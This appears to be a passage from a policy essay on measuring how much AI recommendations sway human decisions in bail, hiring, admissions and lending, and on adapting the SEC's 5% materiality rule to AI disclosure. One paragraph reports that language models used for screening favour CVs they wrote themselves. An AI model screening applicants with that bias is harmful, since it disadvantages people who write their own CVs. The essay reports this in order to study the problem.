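Kosuke Imai and co-authors ran a real version of the loan experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls it the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments with judges. The technology, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, is old by now. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge the score and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit.

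*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from the trial's interim data. Judges' decisions matched the AI recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when it was hidden from them and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when they could see it. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was nearly the same, at 25.2% with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it visible.

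As in the loan example, the changes nearly cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the overall bail rate would have concluded that the recommendations made no difference. When the formula recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% when they saw it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, judges imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% when they saw it.

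Nearly 1,900 decisions were too few to show whether the score's influence was above or below the 5% line. The estimated rise in agreement was 5.6 points, with a margin of error running from about 1.7 to 9.5. Judges also saw the score in some cases and not in others, so habits from one group of cases could have carried over to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' habits can bias such estimates. Imai and co-authors had found no carry-over when they tested for it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

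*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of the same scoring system in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they couldn't see the recommendation and 23.6% when they could. The published percentages imply that agreement rose from about 42% to 48%.

| | Agreement with the output shown | Rise in agreement | Change in outcome rate |
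|---|---|---|---|
| Loan example | 90% | 8 points | 1 point |
| Dane County | 75.5% | 5.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Utah | About 48% | About 6 points | 5.3 points |

The score changed a similar minimum share of decisions in both places, but the outcome rate changed far more in Utah. Utah's judges were much stricter than the formula, and in most disagreements they wanted bail where it recommended release, so nearly all the changes went in the same direction. The judges also disagreed with the recommendation more than half the time, so a regulator who judged independence by the rate of agreement would have called them independent.

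### Hiring, admissions and lending

More recent experiments have found that AI's influence ranges from very strong to almost none. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to pick three of five job candidates in four minutes. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants favoured the White candidates 49% of the time without AI. That rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others.

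Seeing the AI therefore changed at least 40% of choices. If half the participants had used one biased system and half the other, the overall share would have stayed near 50%, hiding the effect.

Participants were poor judges of how much the AI influenced them. Even those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 49 percentage points when the recommendations ran strongly against common stereotypes about race and status, but by only 4 points when the recommendations matched those stereotypes. A recruiter who sincerely says she ignored the AI's score may therefore be right about only some applicants.

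This experiment probably shows close to the most influence a recommendation can have. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little else to go on, and nobody's job was at stake. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found almost no influence on professional admissions officers at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which one's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale, but a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

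The officers always saw some score, though, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without one. Scores may also have affected which applications they read first. Lee and colleagues chose this design because deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical. Hiding a score raises a milder form of the same problem, since one group of applicants will get whichever process turns out to be worse.

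The percentage depends partly on the workplace, so the same software can be above five percent at one bank and below it at another. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their instructions encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. A bank could give that instruction for the month of its test and drop it afterwards.

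Counting changed decisions also works badly when the decision is an amount. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a hypothetical pension portfolio. After seeing an AI recommendation, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, but they generally combined it with their own view. The AI's influence is therefore 81% if any revision counts, and much lower if only full adoption does.

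Lending has the same problem. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese lender whose officers make the final decision after an AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. On approved loans, the difference in profit between the officers' decisions and the AI's recommendations came mainly from the loan amount. If an officer lends $8,000 because of the AI but would have lent $15,000 without it, she approves the loan either way. To detect the AI's influence on the amount, a bank would have to compare how close officers come to the AI's recommended amount when they see it and when they don't.

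### Influence that the estimate misses

An experiment that hides the score from officers measures only what happens after the files reach them. For example, the AI summary for the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital omits the letter explaining why. If officers in both groups read the same summary, the omission affects both groups equally and the experiment can't detect it.

Hiring software can remove people even earlier. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports on tests of AI interviews at a recruitment company that two of the four researchers had ties to. In one experiment, the company invited 25,536 applicants for a developer job to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and about 75% didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted those people but in practice didn't consider them. A test that hid the interview reports from some recruiters would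 miss these applicants if it included only people who had finished the interview.

The shortlist in that experiment had 35 places with or without the AI, so the number of people chosen couldn't change either. In the company's other experiment, which did hide the reports from some recruiters, shortlist sizes were also fixed, but the reports changed who was shortlisted. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them. That gap is uncertain because only 140 people reached the final round. Who gets onto a list also matters for fairness. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that on a real recruitment platform, candidate lists made by AI alone were less fair by gender than lists made by human recruiters.

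An average can also hide effects concentrated on a few people. If 700 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are clear approvals or clear rejections, all 80 changes may fall on the other 300, where the influence is 27%. Or suppose 50 applicants are recent arrivals to the country with short credit histories. If the AI changes 30 of their decisions and 10 of the other 950, its overall influence is 4%, so the bank passes a 5% test even though the AI changed 60% of the decisions about recent arrivals.

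Human reviewers can cause this unevenness themselves. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's research on Kentucky, where a bail reform set recommended defaults based on risk scores. Judges overrode lenient defaults and imposed harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Several small uses of AI can add up. Suppose a bank uses AI to read documents, summarise the file, check for fraud, score the applicant and suggest loan terms, and each step changes 3% of decisions. Each step is below the 5% threshold, but if the steps affect different applicants, together they change 15% of decisions. The SEC's staff require companies to combine small accounting errors for the same reason.

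Adding up the separate results isn't enough, because AI steps can substitute for each other. Suppose the summary and the score both reflect the missed payments. If the bank hides only one, the other still leads the officer to reject the loan, so neither test shows any influence. If the bank hides both, she opens the file, finds the letter from the hospital and approves the loan. The bank therefore has to switch off all the steps at once for the comparison group, which is much more work, particularly if someone then has to type in the documents by hand.

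No single bank or employer can measure the effect of many organisations using the same model. Suppose 25 employers use it and each finds that it changes the outcome for 4% of applicants from acceptance to rejection. If those were different people each time, someone who applied to all 25 would lose one job offer on average. If they were the same people each time, 4% of applicants would lose all 25 offers and the rest would lose none. Each employer would measure 4% in both cases.

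There is some reason to expect such repetition. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred CVs they had written over ones written by people, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. An applicant who writes her own CV could be at a disadvantage wherever employers use such a model to screen applicants.

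### The SEC's list in AI terms

The SEC's staff dealt with a similar weakness in the five percent rule by listing nine qualitative factors that can make a small error material. Most have some equivalent for AI:

| Factor for an accounting error | Equivalent for AI influence | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A small change in a score turns approval into refusal | Close |
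| Conceals an unlawful transaction | The output stands in for a forbidden reason, such as a postcode that tracks race | Close |
| Affects compliance with regulations | The output determines whether the decision complies with credit or discrimination law | Close |
| Masks a change in earnings or another trend | A steady approval rate hides a change in who is refused | Close |
| Concerns a part of the business that managers have called important | The AI affects the step the bank says matters most, such as the interview | Partial |
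| Affects compliance with loan covenants or other contracts | The bank has promised customers that people will decide, or the vendor's terms forbid the use | Partial |
| Increases managers' pay | The AI's influence earns money for the bank or the reviewer at the applicant's expense | Partial |
| Arises from an item that can be measured precisely | The output is a fact someone can check, not a prediction | Partial |
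| Hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | None | None |

The factor about turning a loss into a profit applies most closely when the AI contributes part of a score. If the pass mark is 60 and an applicant would have scored 61 without the AI, an output that lowers her total by two points means the bank refuses her the loan. Two points out of 100 looks trivial, as does a $300,000 error that turns a small loss into a small profit. If the bank already counts changed decisions, however, this factor adds nothing, because every decision in the count has changed from approval to refusal or the reverse.

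Precision is hard to fit into the rule. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure if she knows about it, which is a good reason to disclose even a small use of that figure. But many people would be more upset by a guess about their honesty, which nobody can check.

Analysts' forecasts have no equivalent in lending because nobody publishes predictions of whether a particular woman will get a loan. A pre-approval letter comes closest, but that is the bank's own statement, and refusing her afterwards raises a different problem. The staff also let managers consider how the share price is likely to react, which has no equivalent either. A bank could count how many applicants withdraw after reading a notice, but only after it has sent the notice.

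The staff's treatment of deliberate errors also applies well to AI influence. A bank where the AI's influence is 8% could lower that figure to 4.8% by showing the recommendation on only 60% of its files. If it did so to avoid the notices, a regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence that the bank thought applicants would care.

Even the full list misses some things people want to know. An AI honesty rating that changes one decision in a thousand falls far below the 5% threshold, and none of the nine factors would require the bank to disclose it unless the rating breaks a law or a promise.

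### Using the number as a first filter

The best argument for a number is that it tests what reviewers believe about themselves. Interview notes and formal authority can show that a recruiter was able to reach her own conclusion, but so were the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study. A regulator could also check the result against the bank's stored recommendations, random assignments and decisions. A bank that could show its software changed only 0.5% of decisions could drop a notice that few applicants would have found useful.

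The main argument against the rule is that a 5% change in loan decisions falls entirely on a few applicants, whereas a 5% overstatement of a company's income affects all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. If AI changes 5% of loan decisions, 50 applicants in 1,000 get a completely different result. At a bank with a million applications a year, 4.9%, just under the threshold, is 49,000 people. The experiment can't identify them, so the bank can use it to decide whether to disclose the system but not to determine whether the AI decided a particular refusal.

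The bank would also choose the benchmark, as companies do with accounting errors. If it added 1,000 obviously hopeless applications to the original 1,000, the same 80 changes would fall from 8% to 4% of the total. A rule could prevent this by requiring separate results for borderline cases and for each affected group, but then every group would have to be large enough to measure. The vendor may also update the model next month, which would make the old result unreliable.

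Small deployers can't produce a useful estimate. With 400 applicants a year, half in each group, an estimate of 8% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the real figure could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Getting the margin down to one point would take about 18,000 decisions. If an employer with only two recruiters hides the score from one of them, it also can't separate the effect of the AI from the difference between the two people.

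These costs matter much less if the test is optional. The law could require notice by default and exempt a deployer that shows influence below 5%, provided that no qualitative factor applies and the results hold up for each group. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the exemption and has the data. Small employers would send the notice, which is cheaper than the experiment, but they couldn't afford to seek the exemption as large companies could.

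Vendors could narrow that gap by pooling tests across employers. Fifty employers with 400 applicants each would supply 20,000 decisions, enough for a margin of about one point. But the average would include both careful recruiters and ones who accept every recommendation, so an employer whose recruiters accept everything could claim an exemption based on other employers' results. The vendor could separately test employers whose agreement with the software is close to 100%. Agreement is a poor measure of influence, but it is good enough for choosing which employers to test separately.
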